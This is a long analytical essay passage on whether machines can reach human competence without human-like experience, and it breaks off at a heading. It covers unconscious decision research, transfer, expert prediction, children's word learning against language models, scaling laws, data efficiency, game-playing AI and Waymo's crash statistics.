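The advantage for distraction has not replicated. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) ran the experiment on 399 people, under the conditions that earlier work had suggested were best for producing the effect, and found no advantage. They also pooled the earlier studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the positive results were confined to studies with too few participants to be reliable. There is therefore no good reason to think that the manager combines her many impressions better when she is distracted.

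Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed this literature in *Unconscious influences on decision making* and found most of it inadequate. They argued that a proper test of awareness must be reliable, cover the information that drives the choice, and be given during the choice or very soon afterwards, with the same cues in view. Bechara's open questions about the card game don't meet these standards. Judging by these standards, they thought researchers had greatly exaggerated how much unconscious processes affect decisions.

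The journal printed their review with many replies, a lot of them hostile. Hassin and Milyavsky objected to treating conscious explanations as the default, because this puts the whole burden of proof on those who believe in unconscious influence. Ogilvie and Carruthers agreed that the field needed better tests of consciousness but denied that this justified general scepticism. Both objections have some force. When an experiment fails to show that a player lacked conscious knowledge, it does not follow that the knowledge produced her choice, because she might have noticed her own behaviour and inferred the reason from it. But the critics of unconscious influence have made the stronger case about the particular experiments, which were the main evidence that people *decide* unconsciously, as opposed to learning or perceiving unconsciously.

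### How broad is the experience?

The evidence so far does not show that people draw on broad experience when they make decisions. The chess master and the fire commander both use patterns they learned in their own field. The best evidence that people draw on broad experience comes from tasks that are new to them, where they have no specialised experience to use.

Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, recruited people online to play a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and reaches a goal. Players finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then changed the game's pictures or controls but kept its underlying structure. Some versions replaced the keys, spikes and ladders with plain patches of colour, so players could not tell what anything was for. Others cluttered the background so that objects no longer stood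 out, or made things that worked the same way look different. One version changed how gravity acted. Each of these changes alone slowed people much less than a version that kept players from using any of their knowledge about objects, which took them more than 20 minutes, about ten times as long as the original.

People rely heavily on knowledge they bring to the game, and no player would have thought to list it as a reason for a move. But the knowledge that mattered most was very general: the world contains objects, objects are worth investigating, and things that look the same behave the same. A small child knows all this. Some of it may come from evolution rather than experience, and an adult's performance in a game cannot distinguish the two. The experiment supports premise 1 if the "broad stock" means what nearly everyone knows by primary school. It provides little evidence about later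 experience, such as the dozen projects, the supplier or the kitchen renovation.

Research on transfer, the use in one field of what someone learned in another, gives reason to doubt that people draw much on kitchen experience when they make decisions elsewhere. In the classic experiments, reported in *Analogical problem solving* (1980) and a 1983 sequel, Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in the way. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, and about one person in ten thinks of it unaided. Other people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. Only about three in ten of them then solved the medical problem, but about three quarters did so once the experimenters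 hinted that the story might help. Without the hint, most people did not apply a relevant story they had read a few minutes earlier.

Sala and Gobet reached a similar conclusion about years of practice. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, which some educators had hoped would improve children's intelligence or school results generally. The benefits were smaller in better-designed studies, and almost zero in those that compared the training with another engaging activity. Chess masters, who remember chess positions well, have only the small advantage that Gobet and Simon found when the pieces are on random squares.

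If these results apply to the manager, her sense of how long projects take probably comes less from school essays than she thinks. She may see the parallel when someone points it out, but it probably didn't influence her judgment in the status meeting.

Someone who accepts premise 1 has two decent answers. First, a lifetime provides many examples, not just one story. In Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiments, people who compared two different stories with the same solution were better at spotting it in the medical problem. A manager who has seen several unrelated projects fail in the same way might similarly form a general idea of how things fail. Second, transfer experiments cannot detect the contribution of knowledge that everyone has. A child who takes chess lessons and a child who doesn't can both read faces, follow instructions and guess what the teacher wants. If all of school depends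 on those abilities, comparing the two children will not reveal it.

This second answer seems right, and it reconciles most of the evidence. People have a wide base of common knowledge that they apply to practically everything. They also have deep knowledge of a few fields, which they rarely apply outside those fields. The manager needs both, but neither amounts to everything she has experienced.

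### When experience improves decisions

Decisions that draw on all this experience are often not competent, although the sceptical argument also assumes they are. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, collected 136 comparisons between experts who combined information in their heads and formulas that combined it by a fixed rule. The experts were mostly doctors and psychologists, and they predicted such things as diagnoses, relapses and success in training. The formulas were clearly better in 63 comparisons, the experts were clearly better in eight, and the other 65 were roughly ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, though one might expect a lifetime of reading people to help there.

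If a formula that uses half a dozen numbers predicts as well as a psychologist with 20 years in practice, then most of what she has absorbed was either unnecessary for that prediction or applied too inconsistently to help. This counts against premise 1 more than any of the disputes about consciousness.

Formulas depend on people in ways that these comparisons leave out. Somebody with experience had to decide what was worth predicting and which half-dozen numbers to collect. Formulas also fail when something unusual happens. Paul Meehl, who started this line of research in the 1950s, imagined a formula that predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and pointed out that anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. No formula lists every such exception. People recognise this one because they know in a general way how legs, cinemas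 and plaster casts work, and that knowledge is part of the common base. Meehl also warned that experts make such exceptions far too often, which may be one reason they predict less accurately than formulas overall.

Gary Klein's fire commanders and Grove's clinicians seem to support opposite conclusions about intuition. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of judgement, tried to resolve the difference in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009). They agreed that people can develop trustworthy intuition if two conditions hold: the environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback. Firefighting and chess largely meet both conditions, but picking shares and forecasting distant political events do not, and people who have done either for decades can be confident without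 being any good at it. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

By this standard, the manager's sense that something is wrong deserves much more trust than her estimate of "a month", even if both feel equally certain to her. She has watched people's faces and found out what they meant many times a day since infancy, so she may well be right that the engineer is hiding something. But she has seen only about a dozen projects through to the end. The projects differed, she had to wait months or years to learn whether each guess was right, and her own reaction to a guess may have changed the outcome. A firm that kept good records could probably make a better estimate with a simple formula.

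### What survives of the two premises

Premise 1 should be worded more narrowly. Competent decisions draw on general knowledge of objects, people and language that nearly all adults share, and in most skilled jobs they also draw on many patterns learned from the job itself. Nobody has shown that they draw on the rest of a person's life experience, and research on transfer suggests that they mostly do not. When the outcome can be measured and similar cases recur, a decision may need much less than this general and job-specific knowledge. A competitor to the manager would still need the general knowledge to handle broken-leg cases, and this part of premise 1 remains the strongest after the experiments.

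Premise 2 combines two claims that should be kept separate, because "unconscious" and "unrecorded" are different properties. The infants learned syllable patterns without intending to, but everything they learned from was on a two-minute tape. The fire officer was attentive at every one of his fires and could later describe what he saw, felt and heard in the house, but no document contained his experience until a researcher asked him about it.

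The claim that people learn unconsciously is sound for simple regularities in what they see and hear, and plausible for much of early childhood. It is unproven for complicated adult decisions, and the experiments that once seemed to prove it for those decisions have held up worst. The claim that nobody records the experience does not depend on any of these experiments. It is false for chess, where players write down every move, but largely true for fires and status meetings. It also matters more to someone who wants to build a machine, because an engineer's unrecorded look of embarrassment is just as hard to train a machine on whether or not the manager consciously noticed it.

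## Why do models need so much more data than people, and can the gap be closed?

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets tens of thousands of times as much language as a person meets while growing up. That ratio is a little unfair, because the model can write in dozens of languages and has learned more law and chemistry than any one person. Nobody has worked out how much text it would need to learn only what one 18-year-old knows. It is more informative to compare how models and people improve when given similar amounts of language. Researchers can do this for the first few years of life, while parents can still keep track of a child's words.

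### Children speed up

The psychologist Michael Frank made this comparison in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using checklists on which parents tick the words their child says. The checklists came from five datasets, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese. They covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, with at least three checklists per child.

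Frank treats each word as a bucket. Each time a child hears the word, a drop falls in, and the child starts saying the word once the bucket is full. In mathematical form, the chance that a child says a word depends on the child's ability, θ, and the word's difficulty, δ:

P = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ log(t ÷ 18) + log H

Here t is the child's age in months, H is the number of waking hours in a month, and ξ is how efficiently the child learns. The exponent κ (kappa) is the important number. If κ is 1, the child gets the same amount out of every hour of listening, and a child who has been listening for twice as long has twice the odds of saying any given word. If κ is more than 1, the child gets more out of later hours than earlier ones.

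Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 11.5, his estimate for the largest English dataset, a child's odds of saying a given word rise by 86% between 18 and 19 months. With κ at 1, they would rise by less than 6%, in proportion to the extra month of listening. When Frank fixed κ at 1, his model could fit the data only if typical children would not say some of the words on a toddler's checklist until age 21. The acceleration also matches what parents see. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo may repeat it the next day.

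For comparison, Frank trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI designed in 2019, from scratch on 24 million words of conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well the model predicted each checklist word during training and fitted a curve whose slope is in the same units as κ. The slopes clustered around 1, which means no acceleration. Because this training went over the same text many times, he also trained 180 separate models on amounts from half a million words to the full 24 million, and again found no acceleration. By his fitted curve, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove. That fraction stayed the same however much the model had already read, whereas the children's rate of return rose as they learned.

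The exponent describes how learning changes over time, so these results do not mean that children learn 12 times as efficiently as GPT-2. Frank calls the acceleration a candidate explanation for the data gap but acknowledges its limits. He fitted curves to records of children's development without intervening in their learning, so the study can't show why it speeds up. Parents filled in the checklists, which record what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from toddlers getting better at talking in general. The models are instead scored on how well they predict a word.

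Frank checked whether the difference came from the two ways of fitting curves by using the models' method on the children's data. The exponents were still far above 1. The exact value of κ also depends on counting from birth. If useful listening began only at eight months, the same growth between 18 and 36 months would give a κ of about 8 instead of 11.5, a large drop but still far above the models' exponents.

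### What a child's share of text teaches a model

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard, taken from camera recordings of daily life in 20 English-speaking families. One test measured how often a model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 models trained on a single family's transcripts, which averaged 142,000 tokens, scored 55%. A model trained on all 20 families' transcripts, 2.8 million tokens, scored 67%. On a second test, which involved picking the more plausible of two things in an everyday situation, models scored 50% whether they were trained on one family's transcripts or all 20 families'.

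The BabyLM competition uses larger amounts of text. This year's round, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the usual limits of 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), four models trained under the 100-million-word rules chose the grammatical sentence 74% to 78% of the time. On the everyday-knowledge test that Feng and colleagues used, they scored 52% to 55%, barely better than guessing. They also scored at about chance on a test of tracking things as a text describes changes to them.

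These models had advantages that no child has. The rules allow ten passes over the text, whereas a child hears what is said to her only once, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. The rules also put no limit on computing power, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon also found that some of the best entries used very little speech addressed to children, and that the 2025 winner with 10 million words used none. Making the data more realistic had mixed effects. Even with their advantages, models trained on child-sized data learned a good deal of grammar but generally fell short of people.

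Some of what a model learns at this scale is also shallow. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained a separate model on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and found that each model predicted speech from its own home better than speech from other homes. About 95% of that advantage came from words missing from a model's training text, which can include names and household terms. A program that only counts short runs of words reproduced most of the pattern of similarities between homes. When Feng and Frank drew the 100,000 words from more children, the models got better at predicting speech from the whole group but showed no clear improvement in grammar. At least in this very small experiment, broader experience gave models a wider vocabulary but no obvious general skill.

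The difference between grammar and everyday knowledge helps explain why models need so much data. Current frontier models correctly predict that a dropped cup falls, so text can teach such things, but apparently it takes far more words than a child hears. A child has little need to learn them from words, because she was dropping cups before she could talk. Part of the gap in words may therefore exist because models learn about the world from descriptions of it.

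### What children might have that models lack

If that is right, models also trained on pictures should need fewer words, but the evidence so far is disappointing. The 2024 BabyLM competition had a track for models trained on images and text together, and no entry in it beat the organisers' own baseline models. Still images may be a poor substitute for moving around and touching things, or perhaps nobody has found the right way to combine images and text. Another difficulty for this explanation is that people born blind learn language without any pictures.

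Social interaction may also explain part of the gap. A parent names the thing a child is already looking at, answers her questions and rephrases what she gets wrong, whereas a model in pretraining reads whatever text comes next. Feng and colleagues found that, apart from quantity, features of conversation helped distinguish the transcripts that produced better models. But they compared 175 features across only 25 training sets, so some features will correlate with the results by chance. Their models also read the conversations without taking part, so the study provides little evidence about how much a learner gains from a partner who responds.

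The order in which children meet words and sentences probably matters less. Frank notes that parents generally do not adjust their language finely to a child's level, and he reports that the number of words children hear per hour changes little as they grow. Sorting a model's training text from simple to complex has not reliably improved results. But Bazin and colleagues report substantial effects from choosing what a model sees next based on its own progress, though children may not learn in a comparable way.

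Learning how to learn fits the acceleration best. A child who already knows "cup" can work out what "whisk" means when somebody asks for the whisk and only those two things are on the table. The more words she knows, the more often this works. The idea also has some experimental support. In a study that Frank cites, *Object name learning provides on-the-job training for attention* (2002), Linda Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of unfamiliar objects grouped by shape. The children came to expect that things with the same name have the same shape, and picked up more new object names outside the laboratory. Because the researchers changed what the children learned, the study can test whether earlier learning speeds up later learning, which checklists alone cannot do.

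However, young children are also maturing. Their memory improves, and they recognise words faster, so they can catch more of each sentence. Frank's data can't separate the effects of maturation from those of learning to learn. Ordinary pretraining has no equivalent of maturation, and a language model has the same number of weights throughout training.

Large models do learn how to learn to some extent, since in-context learning lets them pick up an unfamiliar notation from a prompt. But Frank points out that this ability usually appears only after training on vastly more data than any child gets. Patel adds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that training a new skill into a model still takes a great deal of data after pretraining. Companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, while a programmer can learn another language without a hundred professors.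 If pretraining were just a slow way for models to catch up with what people already have, they should need little data to learn new skills afterward.

### Was evolution our pretraining?

Defenders of the models often argue that people don't start from nothing. Evolution has been adjusting brains for hundreds of millions of years, so comparing a newborn with a network of random weights is unfair. On this view, the trillions of tokens stand in for our ancestors' experience, and a person's own 200 million words are only the last stage of training.

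Patel replies that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high. Its 3 billion letters fit into about 750 megabytes, because DNA has only four letters and each can be stored in two bits. A genome of that size cannot contain a separate setting for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections between cells, so nearly all of the settings have to come from development and experience.

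This is a good objection to the claim that evolution gave us our weights, but it doesn't show that evolution gave us little. The program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the weights it produces. A short genome could likewise set up a powerful learning method by specifying how the parts of the brain connect, how connections change with experience, when each part matures, and what a baby finds rewarding. Patel himself thinks evolution probably did something like this, and compares its contribution to finding good training settings and loss functions, which define what training tries to improve. He also mentions that Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, considers the loss functions the more important discovery.

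The genome also has room for a modest amount of actual knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that the grammar of a language takes only about 700 bits, which would fit into the genome's 750 megabytes millions of times over. So the genome's size is no argument against the linguist Noam Chomsky's proposal that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. The BabyLM results count somewhat against the proposal, because models without any built-in rules of grammar learn much of it from 100 million words. But the models take ten passes through those words and still do worse than people, so children may inherit some help with grammar.

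Whichever it was, evolution's contribution has to fit in the genome, which holds a few hundred megabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain. Developers lack something that made human learning efficient, and evolution needed a very long time to find it. But because it contains so little information, finding it might not require much more data than developers already have.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

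Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any current model. Perhaps people learn from so little simply because their brains are enormous. Researchers can test this idea with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and it is usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

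L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of weights and D is its number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from a limited number of weights, and the third is that from limited data.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D. For a given budget, the error is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would help exactly as much as the same percentage increase in D. This happens when

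a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

so the size term is b/a times as large as the data term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow until it equals the old total without making the model any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this model needs, then

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

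A, B and the original amount of data cancel out, so the saving is the same at every scale. With the published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original amount of data.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a graph. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded its results too heavily. Their corrected exponents, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the original advice on balancing model size and data.

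Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. If each connection in the brain counts as one weight, which is a very rough equivalence, the brain is 20 times larger. With either set of constants, making a model 20 times larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of a little over four. Models need at least 50,000 times as much language as people on Patel's figures, so if this law holds, size explains very little of the gap.

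All of this assumes that the model starts at the best balance between size and data. Companies often train smaller models on far more text than that balance calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. For example, the error of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens comes mostly from its small size, so making it larger would help more than it would for a balanced model. The same law implies that an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/80 of the data using the original constants, or about 1/175 with the corrected ones. Even with 1/175 of the data, the larger model would still need more than 400 times the language that a person gets by adulthood.

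The exact numbers are uncertain because a huge model trained on very little text lies far outside the conditions that the law fits well. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five models with the least data for their size, which had done much worse than the formula predicts. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors when size and data are most out of balance. They improved it by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, k. The argument doesn't change, because k cancels out of the calculation, but the exponents a and b have to be refitted, which may change the saving.

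A more basic limitation is that the law summarises only one way of training models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of a similar design to predict text. The constants describe how that method turns data into lower error, and another method would have different constants. If a new method halved B, for example, the data needed for a given level of data error would fall by a factor of about 7 with the corrected exponent, or 12 with the original. Making the model infinitely large would reduce the data needed by about as much. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", which seems right, and Frank's observation that children's learning accelerates suggests the same thing. This is a reason to doubt that developers can close the gap by making present models larger, but it doesn't show that no machine could learn as people do.

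### Getting more out of the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to look for ways to train models on less text, because more was easy to get, but that is changing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. They asked how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Patel thinks a person gets about that much language by adulthood, although the tokens in the study came from web pages.

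The usual way to get more out of limited text is to train a larger model on it repeatedly. This soon stops working because the model begins to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Kim and colleagues increased weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and discourages memorising, to 30 times its usual strength in their largest models. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models together did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. By extending the trend to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimate that this approach could reduce the data needed by a factor of at most 5.17.

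Kim and colleagues got their best result by teaching mathematics to a model that had already finished pretraining. They trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged the copies' predictions, which scored 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, though some of it came from adjusting training settings that had not been chosen for a small amount of data. The model could build on what it already knew, which arguably makes this a closer parallel to an adult learning something new, but it had gained that knowledge by reading an enormous amount of text.

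| Change | Reduction in data needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model 20 times larger | A little over 4 times | Calculated from the Chinchilla law |
| Infinitely large model | 7.1 to 8.5 times | Calculated from the Chinchilla law, with corrected and original constants |
| One model with stronger weight decay | 2.09 times | Measured by Kim and colleagues |
| Five such models averaged | 3.75 times | Measured by Kim and colleagues |
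| Infinitely many, infinitely large models averaged | 5.17 times | Extrapolated by Kim and colleagues |
| Eight models averaged, further training in mathematics | 17.5 times | Measured by Kim and colleagues |
| Reduction needed to match a person's language intake | 50,000 to 1,000,000 times | Calculated from *The data black hole at the center of AI* |

These gains are small compared with the last row. If every advance saved as much as averaging five models did, and the savings multiplied, it would take about eight advances to reach a factor of 50,000. That estimate is optimistic, because advances often overlap and Kim and colleagues have already used the obvious ones. But people have worked seriously on this problem for only a few years, and fairly old techniques cut the data needed by a factor of nearly four in a single paper. The target may also be too high, since a machine that knew only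 what one person knows would presumably need less text than today's models.

Some proposals would replace the current training method rather than adjust it. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, changing the weights in much bigger steps than usual. He expects such a network to perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, then generalise much as people do. If correct, the idea would explain why people mature slowly and forget so much of what they read. A developer could test it first on arithmetic or small images. Gwern himself rates the idea as "unlikely" to be right.

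## Can a machine reach human competence by a different route of learning?

Nobody knows how to make a machine learn language from as few words as a child hears, but developers may not need to. If a machine can become competent by practising in a way that would not work for a person, then premise 3 is false. The machine's inefficiency would matter mainly because it makes the practice more expensive.

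### Why the human route may not matter

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, describes how researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and a more general method that used far more computing power did better. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who objected that people don't play chess that way. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he expects methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, to keep outperforming programs built on human knowledge.

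These cases show that a program can outperform an expert without thinking like one, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so without the expert's experience. A chess program can generate as many positions as it needs, but a speech recogniser needs recordings of people talking, and more computers don't produce more recordings. Sutton also picked fields in which the general method had already won, so his list can't show how often it fails. He wants machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and that description doesn't obviously fit a model trained on much of the internet.

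In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questions whether the brain's efficiency is evidence at all. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough to match people. Evolution would still have made people learn quickly, because a bigger brain needs more energy and makes birth harder, and a longer childhood gives predators and accidents more time. We should therefore expect to find efficient brains whether AGI is near or far. By Bayes' rule,

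odds that AGI is near, given the evidence = earlier odds × P(efficient brain | near) ÷ P(efficient brain | far)

If the two probabilities are about equal, the evidence leaves the odds where they were.

Kokotajlo cites flight as a precedent. Aeroplanes arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, although a sceptic in the 1890s could have correctly pointed out that birds soar without flapping, that nobody knew how they steered, and that evolution had needed an enormous number of generations to produce them. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence and would like someone to study other machines with obvious biological counterparts.

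Kokotajlo also says that a better sceptical argument would have to show that a machine can't do without the property in question, and that engineers won't soon find a way to supply it. He sketches such an argument himself. A machine that learns slowly might manage call-centre work, but by the time it had enough experience of running a corporation, the world would have changed or its mistakes would have cost too much. He was not convinced by this argument, partly because he had not checked its claims.

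The comparison with flight also depends on what people need the machine to do. An aeroplane can't land on a branch, but passengers don't need it to. Some definitions of AGI, however, do require a machine to learn a new job quickly.

### Paying once for every copy

A model that learns very inefficiently can still be worth the cost of training, because a company can spread that cost over every copy of the model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, before becoming a competent programmer. A company might well pay to train a model this way, even though nobody would pay to educate a person like that.

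Suppose training costs F, each use costs c, and a person would charge w for the same work. The model is cheaper once the number of uses, N, is large enough that

F ÷ N + c < w

For example, if a company spends $1 billion teaching a model a task and saves $5 each time the model does it, it breaks even after 200 million uses. If the model needed ten times as much practice at the same unit price, breaking even would take 2 billion uses. Checking invoices may be common enough for that, but restoring church organs is not. Patel therefore applies the argument mainly to common tasks, and thinks AI companies' revenue shows how much those tasks are worth.

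The formula assumes that a company can always get more practice for its machine by spending more money. How true this is varies greatly between playing a board game and working in a kitchen.

### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the clearest historical example of a different route. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues gave a neural network the rules of Go but no human games, so it began by playing at random. For any position, the network estimated how promising each move was (p) and who was likely to win (v). The program used these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations before each move, which gave it better move probabilities (π) than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

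(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is 1 if the player went on to win and −1 if it lost. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) The first term is the error in predicting the result, and the second is smallest when the network's first guess agrees with the conclusion of the search. A better network made the search better, and a better search gave the network better moves to copy.

In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000. The program then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners soon meet the ladder, a simple capturing sequence that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training.

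AlphaGo Zero's skill did not extend beyond Go, and self-play can leave gaps even there. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, but KataGo, a later program by other developers, learns in a similar way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo failed to predict. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. KataGo had played far more games than any person ever will, but evidently too few that involved such rings.

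### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a harder game in some ways, because players act in real time and can't see what their opponent is doing without sending units to scout. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Oriol Vinyals and colleagues first trained DeepMind's program AlphaStar to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games. Many versions of the program then played each other for 44 days. DeepMind estimated that, for an earlier version of AlphaStar, each of these competing programs had practiced for up to 200 years of continuous play. The final version ranked above 99.8% of the people on the game's official ladder.

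Critics object that this skill consisted of fixed habits, which people could find and exploit. The earlier version had won all five of its games against Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional. In an exhibition game in January 2019, Komincz faced a variant that had trained for only seven days and had a more restricted view of the map. He kept flying a few units to the edge of its base, and each time AlphaStar turned its army around to deal with them, while he built the force that won him the game. A good human player would probably have left a few defenders at the base after the second or third time.

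The variant was weaker than the final version, so one defeat is weak evidence of how strong AlphaStar became. But it does illustrate that AlphaStar, unlike a person, could not learn from the match in progress, because its weights did not change while it played. Its developers could only prepare it in advance, partly by using training partners whose sole job was to find weaknesses in the main players. That presumably fixed many weaknesses, but nobody can anticipate every trick an opponent might try.

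### Driving

Driving is a better test than any game because it takes place among strangers who can get hurt. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, while Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20. Cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have had far more practice. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and Transformer reports billions more in simulation.

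At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, the road miles alone come to about 13.6 million hours, roughly 270,000 times Florida's 50 hours. But by 16 a teenager has also been awake for about 93,000 hours, learning how things move and what other people are likely to do. If all those hours count as practice, the ratio falls to about 145. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even with childhood included. Waymo's total falls in that range only if its simulated miles count too.

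The road total also overstates how much practice Waymo needed, because its cars drove most of those miles after they had learned to drive well. But it leaves out years of testing with a person at the wheel.

The latest peer-reviewed safety comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In the company's running count, which now covers nearly five times as many miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury.

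*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that has been submitted to a journal, is a more independent comparison. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

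These results have important limits. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which the driverless cars did not use during the years Teoh and colleagues studied. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The human average includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a lower crash rate does not mean the cars drive better than a careful person. Judging which crashes somebody would have reported is also subjective.

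Injury figures favour Waymo partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless cars from all companies and estimates that having nobody inside explains about 42% of the gap between these cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. Deaths are too rare to compare. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, and Waymo's cars had none.

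The cars also crash differently from human drivers. Jang finds that in fairly serious rear-end collisions, automated cars run into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

Some ordinary knowledge has been harder to teach. According to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials said that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 and has not yet determined the cause.

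People pass school buses illegally too, but a learner can usually learn the rule from one sentence in a handbook. The recall also shows that with shared training, one update can improve thousands of cars overnight, but they may all have the same fault until an update works.

Waymo also gets help from people that a comparison of practice hours leaves out. Its cars can request guidance from remote staff in unfamiliar situations. According to the roboticist Ken Goldberg, its software probably combines learned models with conventional engineering, in which people write down the geometry and physics of a problem. If so, driving is a less clear example of Sutton's lesson than Go.

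### Robots and the missing data

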